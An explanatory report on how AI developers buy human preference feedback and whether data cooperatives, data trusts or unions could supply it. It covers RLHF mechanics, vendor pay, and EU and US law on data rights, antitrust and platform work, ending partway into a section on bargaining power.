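# Data cooperatives, data trusts and worker collectives as suppliers of human feedback to AI developers

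## How AI developers obtain human feedback, and who might supply it collectively

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's output, such as which of two answers is better, how an answer rates on a scale of one to five, or what is wrong with it and why. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use these judgements to train and evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. After that stage it is fluent but does not consistently answer questions helpfully or accurately. Developers train it to do so in a later stage, called post-training, and human feedback is one of the main sources of data for that stage.

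Developers mostly buy this feedback from firms that hire contractors, or collect it from their own users one person at a time. Some economists and computer scientists have proposed that contributors, meaning everyone who gives feedback, paid or unpaid, should instead belong to an organisation that they control or that has a duty to act for them. Developers would have to reach an agreement with that organisation, which might be a data cooperative, a data trust or a union. Whether any of these could supply feedback depends a good deal on what giving feedback involves, which is easiest to see in a single judgement.

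### From one judgement to a trained model

Suppose a user types the prompt "My boiler has been broken for two weeks. Can I stop paying rent?" The developer runs its model on the prompt twice and gets two different responses, because the model's choice of words is partly random. Response A is a cautious answer, which explains that the rules vary from place to place, that a tenant who withholds rent can face eviction, and that the sensible first steps are to write to the landlord and call a local advice service. Response B is a plain yes with a defiant letter attached. A contributor, perhaps a lawyer paid by the hour, compares the two and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one item of preference data, the most common form of human feedback.

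Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers ask people to choose between answers because recognizing a good answer is far easier than writing one. The chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course, Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale without ties, but its researchers reduced each rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as almost everyone does. If a lawyer thinks one answer is right on the law but the other is kinder in tone, the training data records only which answer the lawyer chose.

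The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Scores come from choices by way of a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, the difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of preferring A is 1/1.37, or 0.73. With equal scores it would be 0.50, and with a gap of 3 it would be 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. The lawyer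 chose A, so the penalty is 0.31 and the adjustment widens the gap a little. Had she chosen B, the penalty would have been 1.31, and the adjustment would have been larger and in the opposite direction.

The standard formula gives each response one score regardless of who is judging, so the scores depend on the mix of contributors. Suppose 90% of people in one group prefer response A, and 30% in another group do. If the developer draws equally on both groups, 60% of choices favour A, and the best-fitting score gap is about 0.4. If four fifths of the contributors come from the first group, 78% of choices favour A and the gap grows to about 1.3. The reward model then treats A as much the better answer because the developer recruited a different mix of people, even though nobody's preferences changed.

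The last step is reinforcement learning, which gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them in place of human contributors, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements used for the latest models.

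After training, the developer can delete the record of the lawyer's choice, but the choice's effect on the model remains unless the developer retrains the model. Such records also become outdated quickly. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative of it, and that a batch that does not fit the developer's systems can become outdated before anyone uses it. A group of contributors therefore cannot build up a stock of judgements for this purpose and wait for a good offer, because they need the developer to show them its model's answers first.

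### Who writes the rules

The lawyer in the example made only one of the decisions involved, and other people had made most of the others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the annotators who rank a model's outputs from the project managers and clients who often decide which values the rankings should favour. Lambert describes a typical purchase in which the developer and the vendor sign a contract, then agree on long instructions for each task that cover corner cases and priorities. The developer's model generates the candidate responses, and either the developer or the vendor may supply the prompts. In some interfaces, contributors write the prompts themselves as they converse with the model. Researchers have asked whether the same people should also judge the responses, since they may favour answers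 that flatter them.

A small contract of this sort costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. Data arrives weekly, and the developer expects to throw out much of the early material while the two sides refine the instructions. It hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, and their default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Lambert estimates that millions of dollars' worth of judgements probably never reach a finished model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business. A new supplier would therefore have to find the right people at short notice, retrain them as the instructions change and deliver on a fixed day.

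Contributors see the instructions for their own tasks, but the public rarely does. OpenAI released its labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it. Contributors often learn little about where their work goes. Journalist Josh Dzieza's 2023 article *AI Is a Lot of Work* describes annotators working on code-named projects for clients they could not identify. Vendors, however, know a great deal about contributors. Hackers who broke into Mercor, one of the largest vendors, in March 2026 took contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans, recorded interviews and facial biometrics, along with internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*).

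### The market in 2026

Outsourcing firms hire and manage workers and deliver finished data. They can pay very little. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan employees of one such firm, Sama, took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. The labels trained a filter for harmful content rather than a reward model, but the same kind of firm supplies data for both.

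Alongside them, marketplaces for expert contractors have grown up, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake. They recruit lawyers, doctors, engineers and bankers to rate a model's answers in their own field or show it a better approach. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But an earlier Bloomberg article, which Slashdot summarised under the title *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, put Mercor's contract roles at $20 to $185 an hour and included medical secretaries and private detectives among the occupations it was recruiting.

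Survey panels are a third source. Prolific, a British company that built its business on finding participants for academic research, has a pool of more than 200,000 people, and specialists now make up 30% of its participants, PYMNTS reports. Prolific's *Introducing domain experts* recommends that customers pay at least $30 an hour for language specialists, $50 for programmers and scientists, and $100 for healthcare professionals. The company tells lawyers who answer one of its advertisements that they will take a skills test of 10 to 15 minutes and, if they pass, can expect clients to offer up to $150 an hour. Every leading laboratory has also either built an internal pool of annotators or taken a stake in a vendor, but all of them still buy from outside, according to Asplund in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*.

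Users of AI products also supply feedback. ChatGPT sometimes shows a person two answers and asks which is better. Many other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. Lambert writes that some companies train on these signals while others only use them to compare models, and that it is hard to know from the outside which they do. Users aren't paid for these judgements, but the judgements can be worth money to others. Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, was earning revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell this kind of testing to businesses.

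Developers' total spending is uncertain. *Feeding the machine*, a report on the data vendors, states that there are no good statistics and gives a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion in one year, apparently 2025, with the vast majority coming from about five companies. Oxford Economics, in *The economic impact of the data annotation industry*, put the American market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024. Neither figure isolates preference data. The Oxford Economics study counts annotation of every kind, and Scale AI, itself a vendor, hosts it.

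Mercor's finances are better documented. The Information, which saw its financial documents, reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of the previous year. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The more familiar figure of $2 billion is June's revenue multiplied by twelve. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, reports that about two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, or roughly $410 million in six months. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) put the number of people Mercor pays by the hour at about 30,000 in February, which would make the average some $13,700 each for the half-year. This estimate is crude because the workforce may have changed in size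 since then, but it suggests that most people work intermittently or earn well below the headline rates.

A supplier owned by its contributors could try to keep the remaining third for them, less what it spent on recruiting, testing and selling. It would be competing for that money with Mercor, which has a network of more than five million experts, by Lazarus's account. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). The product is also changing, as Mercor's experts now write practice tasks and scoring rubrics, which list criteria for deciding whether a model has done a job properly. Unlike a comparison, a rubric can be reused to judge many answers.

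### Cooperatives, trusts and worker collectives

A data cooperative is an organisation that its members own and democratically control, and that lets them pool their data and decide together how others may use it. Fink (2024), in *Data cooperative*, places it in the wider cooperative movement, with voluntary membership, democratic control by members, and managers who owe members a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation of care and loyalty). Fink's example is MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative whose members can see which groups use their records and for what, and can change the permissions at any time. Fink also warns that many organisations called data cooperatives are not legally cooperatives. Petreski and Cheong (2024), in *Data Cooperatives*, reviewed the literature and found five defining characteristics, including collective benefit, fiduciary responsibility and "subversiveness".

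In a data trust, trustees manage data, or people's legal rights over data, under a duty to the beneficiaries. The beneficiaries need not own the trust or vote in it. The trustees' duty protects them, and a court can enforce it if the arrangement is a trust in the strict legal sense. The General Practice Data Trust, an English pilot that began in 2022, explored whether patients might let trustees make decisions about research on the records held by their family doctors.

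Data workers label, rate, write or moderate data for pay. A worker collective is a union, association or worker-owned firm through which they act together on wages, working conditions or the use of their work. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, most of them through outsourcing firms, voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union.

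None of these designs fits human feedback exactly. MIDATA's members already have health records when a researcher asks to use them, whereas a preference judgement exists only once a developer has supplied responses and a person has spent time reading them. In that respect, giving feedback is more like doing work than sharing a medical record, which favours the union model. But most users who press a thumbs-up button have no employer to bargain with over it, and an hourly wage does not determine what a developer may later do with a judgement.

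### Where the proposal came from

The idea that people should bargain together over data is older than the present market for feedback. In 2018 Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff, Diego Jiménez-Hernández, Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl published an economics paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* It argues that technology companies treat users' data as capital, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whoever gathers it. In the paper's account, this overlooks users' part in making the data, gives them little reason to improve it and concentrates the gains in a few firms. Treating data as labour would mean paying for it. The paper predicts resistance from the dominant platforms, which were the main buyers of data and had benefited from getting it free.

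A platform gains very little from one person's data and loses even less if that person refuses to supply it. Lanier and Weyl addressed this problem later the same year in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*. They proposed "mediators of individual data", organisations that would negotiate royalties or wages with technology companies on their members' behalf and owe those members a duty of loyalty. The proposal combines the bargaining of a union with the obligations of a trustee, and later writing on data cooperatives and data trusts has tended to develop one or the other.

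Generative AI revived the argument. In a 2025 position paper, Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li called for collective bargaining between AI developers and the people who produce the information that models depend on. They proposed that trusted, guild-like intermediaries represent these people, chiefly journalists, researchers and creative professionals. The proposal extends naturally to people who rate model outputs, though the fit is odd. The lawyer paid $400 an hour already has her data treated as labour, but she has no say in the guidelines or in how her work is used. Little has changed since 2018 for the ChatGPT user who clicks on the better of two answers.

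A collective supplier of human feedback would therefore have to meet several requirements that a vendor like Mercor can ignore or settle with money. It would need bargaining power over a few large buyers who could turn to other contractors, their own users or AI feedback. It would have to keep members who might do as well by selling alone or by letting others pay for the organisation. Its members' judgements would have to be careful enough to train on and, if it claimed to speak for more than its members, similar to those of the wider public. Because judgements are hard to remove from a trained model, it would also need a way to answer to its members for how developers used their judgements.

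## Cooperatives, trusts and unions: how each would supply feedback and what the law allows

Suppose a developer wants doctors to make 50,000 comparisons of answers to medical questions. At four minutes each, the comparisons would take about 3,300 hours. Paying the doctors $100 an hour, the minimum Prolific recommends for healthcare professionals, would cost about $333,000. If the developer pays $500,000, or $10 a comparison, a third is left for whoever recruits the doctors, tests them and deals with the developer. Mercor keeps roughly the same share. With 500 doctors, each would make 100 comparisons in a little under seven hours and earn $667.

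A data cooperative, a data trust or a union could each help fill this order. The table shows how the arrangements would differ. The union in the last column represents the staff of an outsourcing firm that employs the doctors.

| | Data cooperative | Data trust | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to the deal | The board, under rules the members voted for; each doctor also agrees to take part | The trustees, within the limits of the trust deed | The firm agrees with the developer; the union agrees only with the firm |
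| Who holds any rights in the judgements before the sale | The cooperative, if its members' contracts transfer them | The trustees, on behalf of the beneficiaries | The firm |
| Who owes duties to whom | The board to the members | The trustees to the beneficiaries | The union to all the staff it represents |
| Who gets the money | Doctors for their work; members share any surplus | Doctors for their work; the deed settles where the rest goes | Doctors as wages; the firm keeps the margin |
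| How a person leaves | Resigns, but past sales stand | As the deed allows | Resigns from the union or from the job |

### Selling a product or bargaining over work

The cooperative's members keep the surplus. If recruiting, testing and selling cost $120,000, about $47,000 remains, and dividing it in proportion to the work each doctor did would add $93 to each one's pay. Arranging for members to leave is harder. Fink writes that members should be able to revoke access to their data at any time, so the data must stay under the cooperative's control. One proposed method is for buyers to send their programs to the cooperative and receive only the results. A developer could in principle train a reward model that way, but it would have to run its training code on the cooperative's computers. If it instead takes a copy of the comparisons, as buyers do now, a doctor who resigns mainly withholds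 future work.

A trust needs property for the trustees to hold. English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property, but they allow trustees to hold rights under a contract. The trustees could therefore hold the developer's promises about payment and use, and the copyright in any reasons the doctors wrote. They could not hold the doctors' future working hours, so to fill the order they would need a separate agreement with each doctor and would be running a labelling business as well as a trust. In return, the trustees would owe the beneficiaries strict duties, such as not profiting from their position without permission. The deed could name the patients of a group of clinics as beneficiaries instead of the doctors, since the patients have more at stake in the answers. Under English law, the beneficiaries can end the trust if they are all adults and all agree, but one person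 can withdraw only if the deed provides for it.

The union bargains with the outsourcing firm that employs the staff and never sells the comparisons itself. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment with a union that most of the staff have chosen. The developer is the firm's customer and has no such duty unless it controls the staff's conditions closely enough to count as a joint employer. A 10% raise would cost the firm $33,000, a fifth of its margin, and it might try to pass that cost on to the developer. The union can also ask for limits on what the developer does with the judgements, but the firm can probably decline to discuss them, because they concern its product more than its employees' conditions. American unions must represent everyone in the bargaining unit fairly, including non-members,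 so a doctor who resigns from the union keeps the negotiated wage.

A union bargains over work because the employer already owns the results. A cooperative or trust is an intermediary between self-employed contributors and the buyer, so it has a product to license. With preference data, the work and the product are hard to separate, because a cooperative that sets a price for a dataset is in effect also setting a price for its members' hours.

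A worker-owned labelling firm avoids some of this difficulty. Fink distinguishes worker-owned cooperatives from producer-owned ones, whose members supply data and benefit from its sale, and notes that existing data cooperatives tend to be producer-owned. In a worker-owned firm, the members are the staff. The firm owns what they make in the course of their jobs, sells it as Mercor would, and returns the profit to them. This arrangement suits people who label data most days, but a doctor who spends seven hours on one order may not want to become an employee.

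### What a contributor owns in a judgement

A doctor who clicks on answer A has probably created nothing that copyright protects. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that copyright protects original expression but not facts, however much work went into collecting them. The doctor's preference for A is a fact, and a choice between two buttons leaves almost no room for originality. A counterargument comes from *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), in which a federal appeals court protected a publisher's estimates of collectible coins' values because its editors had used skill and judgement to arrive at each price. A doctor's score on a fine scale somewhat resembles those estimates, but a single preference resembles them much less.

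Unlike plain comparisons, written reasons can be protected by copyright. If a self-employed doctor writes a paragraph explaining that answer B would delay treatment for a stroke, that paragraph is original text, and she owns the copyright until she signs it away. Corrections and scoring rubrics may qualify too. As developers buy more rubrics and fewer plain comparisons, contributors are producing more work that they can legally own.

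EU law also gives the maker of a database a separate right, lasting 15 years, to stop others extracting a substantial part of it. The maker is whoever takes the initiative and the financial risk, which would be the vendor, the developer or the cooperative rather than an individual doctor. Even their claim is doubtful, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that the investment must go into obtaining existing material, checking it or presenting it, and that money spent creating the data does not count. Most of the $333,000 in the medical order pays doctors to create comparisons. A cooperative would have a better claim if it also spent heavily on checking them.

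An individual contributor's strongest rights in Europe are those over personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a script are information about both the candidate and the examiner. A doctor who marks a model's answers is in much the same position as that examiner. But in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) the court added that data labelled with a code number may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the person. A developer that receives "contributor 4127 chose A" may therefore not hold the doctor's personal data, even though the vendor that knows her name does.

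Where the GDPR does apply, a contributor can ask for a copy of the data and, in some circumstances, have it erased or moved elsewhere. These rights give people control over information about themselves, but they do not include a right to be paid. They are also of limited use for building a rival dataset. A doctor might recover only a list of her choices, such as "A, B, B, A", which is worthless without the prompts and responses. The developer can try to withhold those as trade secrets.

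A contributor also cannot simply hand these rights to a cooperative. Bietti, Etxeberria and colleagues (2021), in *Data Cooperatives in Europe*, found no provision in the GDPR for delegating them, apart from the right to have an organisation lodge complaints and seek remedies on a person's behalf. A cooperative needs its own legal ground for handling members' data, such as consent, a contract with the member or a legitimate interest. Former members keep their rights against the cooperative and can ask how long it will hold their records. Trade unions have special permission to process sensitive data about members and former members for their legitimate aims, but may not share it outside the union without consent.

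### Contracts that leave a steward nothing to hold

Most of the control over a judgement therefore comes from contracts, and the usual contract gives it to the buyer. The participation agreement of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, assigned all ownership rights in a worker's output to the customer as soon as the worker performed the task. ChatGPT users agree that OpenAI may use their feedback on its services without restriction or compensation. A contributor who has agreed to terms like these no longer has the same rights to give to a cooperative or a trust.

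An outside steward would have to sign up contributors before they made agreements with anyone else. PRS for Music, the British collecting society, does this with songwriters, who assign it the right to license public performances of their existing and future songs when they join. A publisher that signs one of them later cannot acquire that right, because the songwriter has already transferred it. PRS can do this because the law recognises a right in every song from the moment it is written. A plain preference carries no comparable right, so a cooperative could rely only on each member's promise to work through it. If a member broke that promise and sold comparisons directly, the cooperative might sue the member, but it would have little claim against a developer that had bought in good faith.

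A cooperative is in its strongest position before it delivers its data. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start from the fact that copying information costs almost nothing, so anyone who wants to earn a return on producing it has to limit its spread. A cooperative that keeps its comparisons confidential may be able to protect them as a trade secret and release them only on agreed terms. Those terms bind the developer that signs them, but not necessarily a third party that later obtains a copy. Because the responses being compared usually come from the developer's own unreleased model, the developer will also want confidentiality terms, which could stop the cooperative from selling the same comparisons to anyone else.

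### When agreeing on a price becomes a cartel

If the 500 doctors are self-employed, competition law treats them as 500 small businesses. If they agree that none of them will compare medical answers for less than $100 an hour, they are fixing a price, which the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty generally prohibit. Low pay and a good cause are no defence in American law. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients at public expense refused new cases until the city raised their fees to $35 an hour. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott had been illegal.

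In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labour is not a commodity, and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 together exempt workers who organise over pay and conditions from antitrust law. The exemption clearly covers employees, but for independent contractors much depends on whether they are selling labour or goods. In *Columbia River Packers v. Hinton* (1942), the Supreme Court refused the exemption to a union of fishermen who sold their catch to canneries, because the dispute concerned the price of fish. In 2022 a federal appeals court granted it to jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race for their usual fees. The court held that they could qualify even if they were independent contractors, because the dispute was over payment for their labour.

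Doctors bargaining over an hourly rate resemble the jockeys, while a cooperative that licenses a file of finished comparisons more closely resembles the fishermen, even if the same doctors did the same work. Contributors who organize to control a product may therefore lose the exemption that protects them when they bargain over work. The Federal Trade Commission supported the jockeys' position in a January 2025 policy statement, by three votes to two, but such statements do not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

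A cooperative has other defences. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled against an agreement among independent doctors on maximum fees, but it distinguished them from partners who pool capital and share the risk of loss. Such partners count as one firm, which may set its own prices. This distinction favours the worker-owned labelling firm. It could also help a cooperative whose members shared the risk of an order, for example by going unpaid if the developer rejected the data.

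A different argument comes from *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), in which the Supreme Court declined to treat a blanket licence covering thousands of composers' songs as automatically illegal, partly because the licence was a new product that no composer could have sold alone. A dataset in which three doctors judge every answer and a fourth settles disagreements might be treated the same way. A court would then weigh the benefits of pooling against the harm to competition. The composers could still license their songs separately, so a cooperative would be safer if it let members work for other vendors, although buyers could then hire those members through the vendors instead.

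Farmers have a clearer exemption. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets agricultural producers process and market their products through a common association and agree on prices. The association must operate for its members' mutual benefit, and it must either limit each member to one vote or cap dividends at 8% a year. It may not handle more produce from non-members than from members, by value. The Secretary of Agriculture can intervene if the association raises prices unduly. These conditions would suit a data cooperative, but the courts have limited the exemption to farmers. In *National Broiler Marketing Association v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court denied it to a group of chicken companies because some members raised no chickens themselves. To exempt data cooperatives, Congress would have to pass a similar law, as it did for fishermen in 1934.

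Vincent and colleagues make a more limited proposal, that competition authorities clarify the law or create safe harbours for joint ventures of information producers. They point out that American states may be able to help, because federal competition law does not apply to conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. Massachusetts voters approved a scheme of this kind for ride-hailing drivers in 2024. But ride-hailing takes place within a state's borders, whereas 500 doctors rating answers online might live in forty states. Moving the negotiations to trustees would not solve the problem either, because the Sherman Act expressly covers combinations "in the form of trust", the arrangement Standard Oil had used to bring competing companies under common control.

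Europe gives self-employed people more room, again when they are selling labour. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines cover people who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own personal work. Their collective agreements on working conditions fall outside Article 101 if their position is comparable to that of employees. The guidelines treat it as comparable if they earn at least half their work income from one customer, work side by side with a customer's employees, or find work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also says it will not act against agreements with a customer that has turnover above €2 million or at least ten staff, which includes every leading AI developer. But this commitment does not bind the courts, and the guidelines exclude people who merely exploit assets, such as by renting out a flat. The guidelines readily cover agreements on fees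 for new comparisons, but royalties on an old dataset are much harder to bring within them.

### The Data Governance Act

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 (official text on EUR-Lex) defines data cooperatives. It regulates their services as a type of "data intermediation service", which sets up commercial relationships between people or organisations with data and those who want to use it. Members may be individuals to whom the data relates, one-person businesses, or small and medium-sized companies. The cooperative's main objectives must include helping members exercise their rights and negotiating terms before they consent to the use of their data. Each member decides whether to consent, and members cannot waive their GDPR rights, so a vote of the 500 doctors could settle the terms on offer but could not consent on behalf of a doctor who disagreed. The definition does not require one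 vote per member or a share of the income, both of which the cooperative movement considers central to being a cooperative.

A provider must notify a national authority before it starts, and can then operate across the EU. It must act much like a neutral broker, running the intermediation through a separate legal entity and using the data only to pass it on to users. It must offer both buyers and contributors fair and non-discriminatory access, including on price. When it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interest, advise them on intended uses before they consent, and give them a way to withdraw. An explanatory recital goes further and describes a fiduciary duty. National authorities can impose fines, suspend a service or shut it down.

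Some of these conditions would be awkward for the medical order. The cooperative could not also train its own medical reward model on the comparisons and sell it. It could curate the data only at the members' request or with their approval, so its membership agreement would need to cover the removal of careless judgements. If its members wanted to refuse a particular developer, it would need published criteria that applied to everyone. The Act also preserves competition law in full. Even though a recognised data cooperative's defined purpose includes negotiating for its members, self-employed doctors who belonged to one would still need one of the arguments above to show that they are not a cartel.

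The cooperative might fall outside the Act. The Act excludes services that obtain data from "data holders", add substantial value to it and license the result without bringing holders and buyers into a commercial relationship. A cooperative that bought its members' comparisons outright, checked them and sold a finished dataset would come close to fitting this exclusion. But the Act's definition of a data holder leaves out an individual to whom the data relates, and a doctor's judgements may well be data about the doctor, so the exclusion might not apply. A worker-owned firm selling the output of its own staff has a simpler case for falling outside the Act, because it is not an intermediary between other parties.

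Doctors willing to work unpaid could use a second scheme, which the Act calls data altruism. A registered non-profit may collect data for purposes such as healthcare or scientific research, with the consent of the people concerned, who may receive compensation only for the costs of making their data available. The scheme could support a public collection of medical judgements, but the doctors could not earn $100 an hour from it.

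### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several of the EU's digital laws. A compromise draft from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of its rules on intermediaries into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and intermediaries that register could use an official label. Large and medium-sized intermediaries could offer other services through a functionally separate unit instead of a separate legal entity, and small ones would not need a separate unit. One reason the draft gives for the change is that the present rules are too strict for intermediaries to find a sustainable financial model. The draft keeps the best-interest duty and the rule on fair access, but only as conditions for registration.

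A small feedback cooperative would find these rules much easier to comply with, because it could test, train and broker within one organization. But its members would lose some protection, because a commercial intermediary could stay unregistered and escape the best-interest duty. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, a critique from a network of digital-rights groups, makes a related objection, arguing that the trust label carried enforceable obligations because registration was mandatory.

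EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) summarised a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees, which also contains new rules on intermediaries. Negotiations between the Council and Parliament can begin only after Parliament votes, so the Data Governance Act still applies in December 2026.

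The same package's changes to the GDPR could matter more to contributors. The Commission had wanted to exclude some data that carries a code instead of a name from the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments would keep the present definition and add standards for coding data this way. Rudl adds that the governments would also allow companies with a "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without consent, subject to a right to object. The Data Governance Act assumes that a cooperative negotiates before its members consent, but the cooperative has little to bargain with if the developer does not need their consent. The members could still object together, but only after a developer had decided to use their data. This would affect ordinary users most, because a developer that wants new comparisons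 from doctors would still have to persuade them to do the work.

Unions have reason to be concerned about the Omnibus. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their employment rights, and a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Omnibus would weaken workers' data-protection rights, as Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus*.

### Platform-work law

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 could turn some self-employed contributors into employees. It covers digital labour platforms that organise paid work by individuals, online or in person, and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls a person, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to prove otherwise. A marketplace that sets a doctor's rate, tracks her time and automatically removes her when her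 agreement with other raters falls might meet that test. As an employee, she could bargain through a union without any risk of forming a cartel.

Several of the directive's provisions would help contributors who remain self-employed. Platforms must provide a channel for people to contact one another and their representatives privately, which would be useful to raters who work alone under code names. Platforms must also explain how automated systems affect people's work and have a human review certain decisions on request. People can take with them the personal data, including ratings, that the platform's systems generated about their work. A doctor with a good accuracy record at one marketplace might use it to join a cooperative without sitting another test.

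Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so in a country that has not passed such a law, a contributor cannot sue a marketplace for breaching the directive alone and has to rely on existing employment law. The directive also applies only to work performed in the EU, so it does not cover moderators in Nairobi who work for European customers.

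Rules from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, could reach further. At its annual conference in June 2025, delegates chose to draft a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation on platform work, with a second round of negotiations scheduled for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The ILO's 1948 freedom of association convention already gives workers "without distinction whatsoever" the right to form organisations of their own choosing, and the ILO's supervisory bodies apply it to the self-employed. It protects data workers' right to form an association, but does not oblige developers to buy from one.

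## Bargaining power: what a developer loses when contributors withhold feedback

What organised contributors can win in a negotiation depends on how much worse off the developer would be without them.

### One contributor and a thousand

Suppose that feedback from n people is worth

V(n) = 100(1 − e^(−n/300))

to a developer, in any unit of money. The value rises quickly and then levels off, because later contributors mostly repeat what earlier ones have already taught the model. With 1,000 people it reaches 96.4. Suppose also that contributing costs them nothing and that each bargain splits the gain equally between the two sides.

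A person who bargains alone after the other 999 have agreed can withhold only the value she adds, V(1,000) − V(999), or about 0.012. She gets half of that, and a thousand such bargains total about 6. If all thousand bargain together and the developer has no alternative, they can withhold the full 96.4, so they get about 48. If the developer can replace them all for 20, it loses only 20 if they refuse, so they get 10. Their feedback is worth the same in both cases, but the cost of replacing them limits what they can charge.

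| How the thousand people bargain | Total they receive |
|---|---|
| Separately | 6 |
| In ten groups of 100 | 7 |
| In two groups of 500 | 15 |
| As one group | 48 |
| As one group, if replacing them costs 20 | 10 |

If replacing all the contributors costs less than about 12, they gain nothing by organising. The developer would then rather replace any one person than do without her, so contributors get half the replacement cost whether they bargain together or separately.

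Rival cooperatives also weaken each other, because when one withholds feedback, the developer loses only what the others do not supply. Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, which models platforms that collect a user's data and sell it to a buyer. The buyer pays each platform only for what its data adds to the other platforms' data, so extra platforms make the buyer better off but not necessarily the user. Users do not own these platforms as members own a cooperative, but ownership does not change what the buyer is willing to pay.

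Real contributors give up time, which leaves less to bargain over. In the medical order, if a vendor would supply the same comparisons for $500,000, the developer and the cooperative bargain only over the cooperative's $47,000 surplus. An equal split would halve each doctor's share of it, from $93 to about $47.

The doctors could ask for more once the work had started, because a developer that loses its raters in the third week of a six-week order has to find and train new ones and delay its model. But a joint refusal by self-employed people may be illegal, as it was for the Washington lawyers. Members also have to keep to the refusal, which is difficult to ensure. If 100 of the thousand people in the example supply the developer anyway, the other 900 get 34 instead of 48.

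### When one person's data predicts another's

Economists who study personal data also attribute its low price to data externalities. A platform that buys one person's data learns something about similar people too, so the sale affects people who took no part in it.

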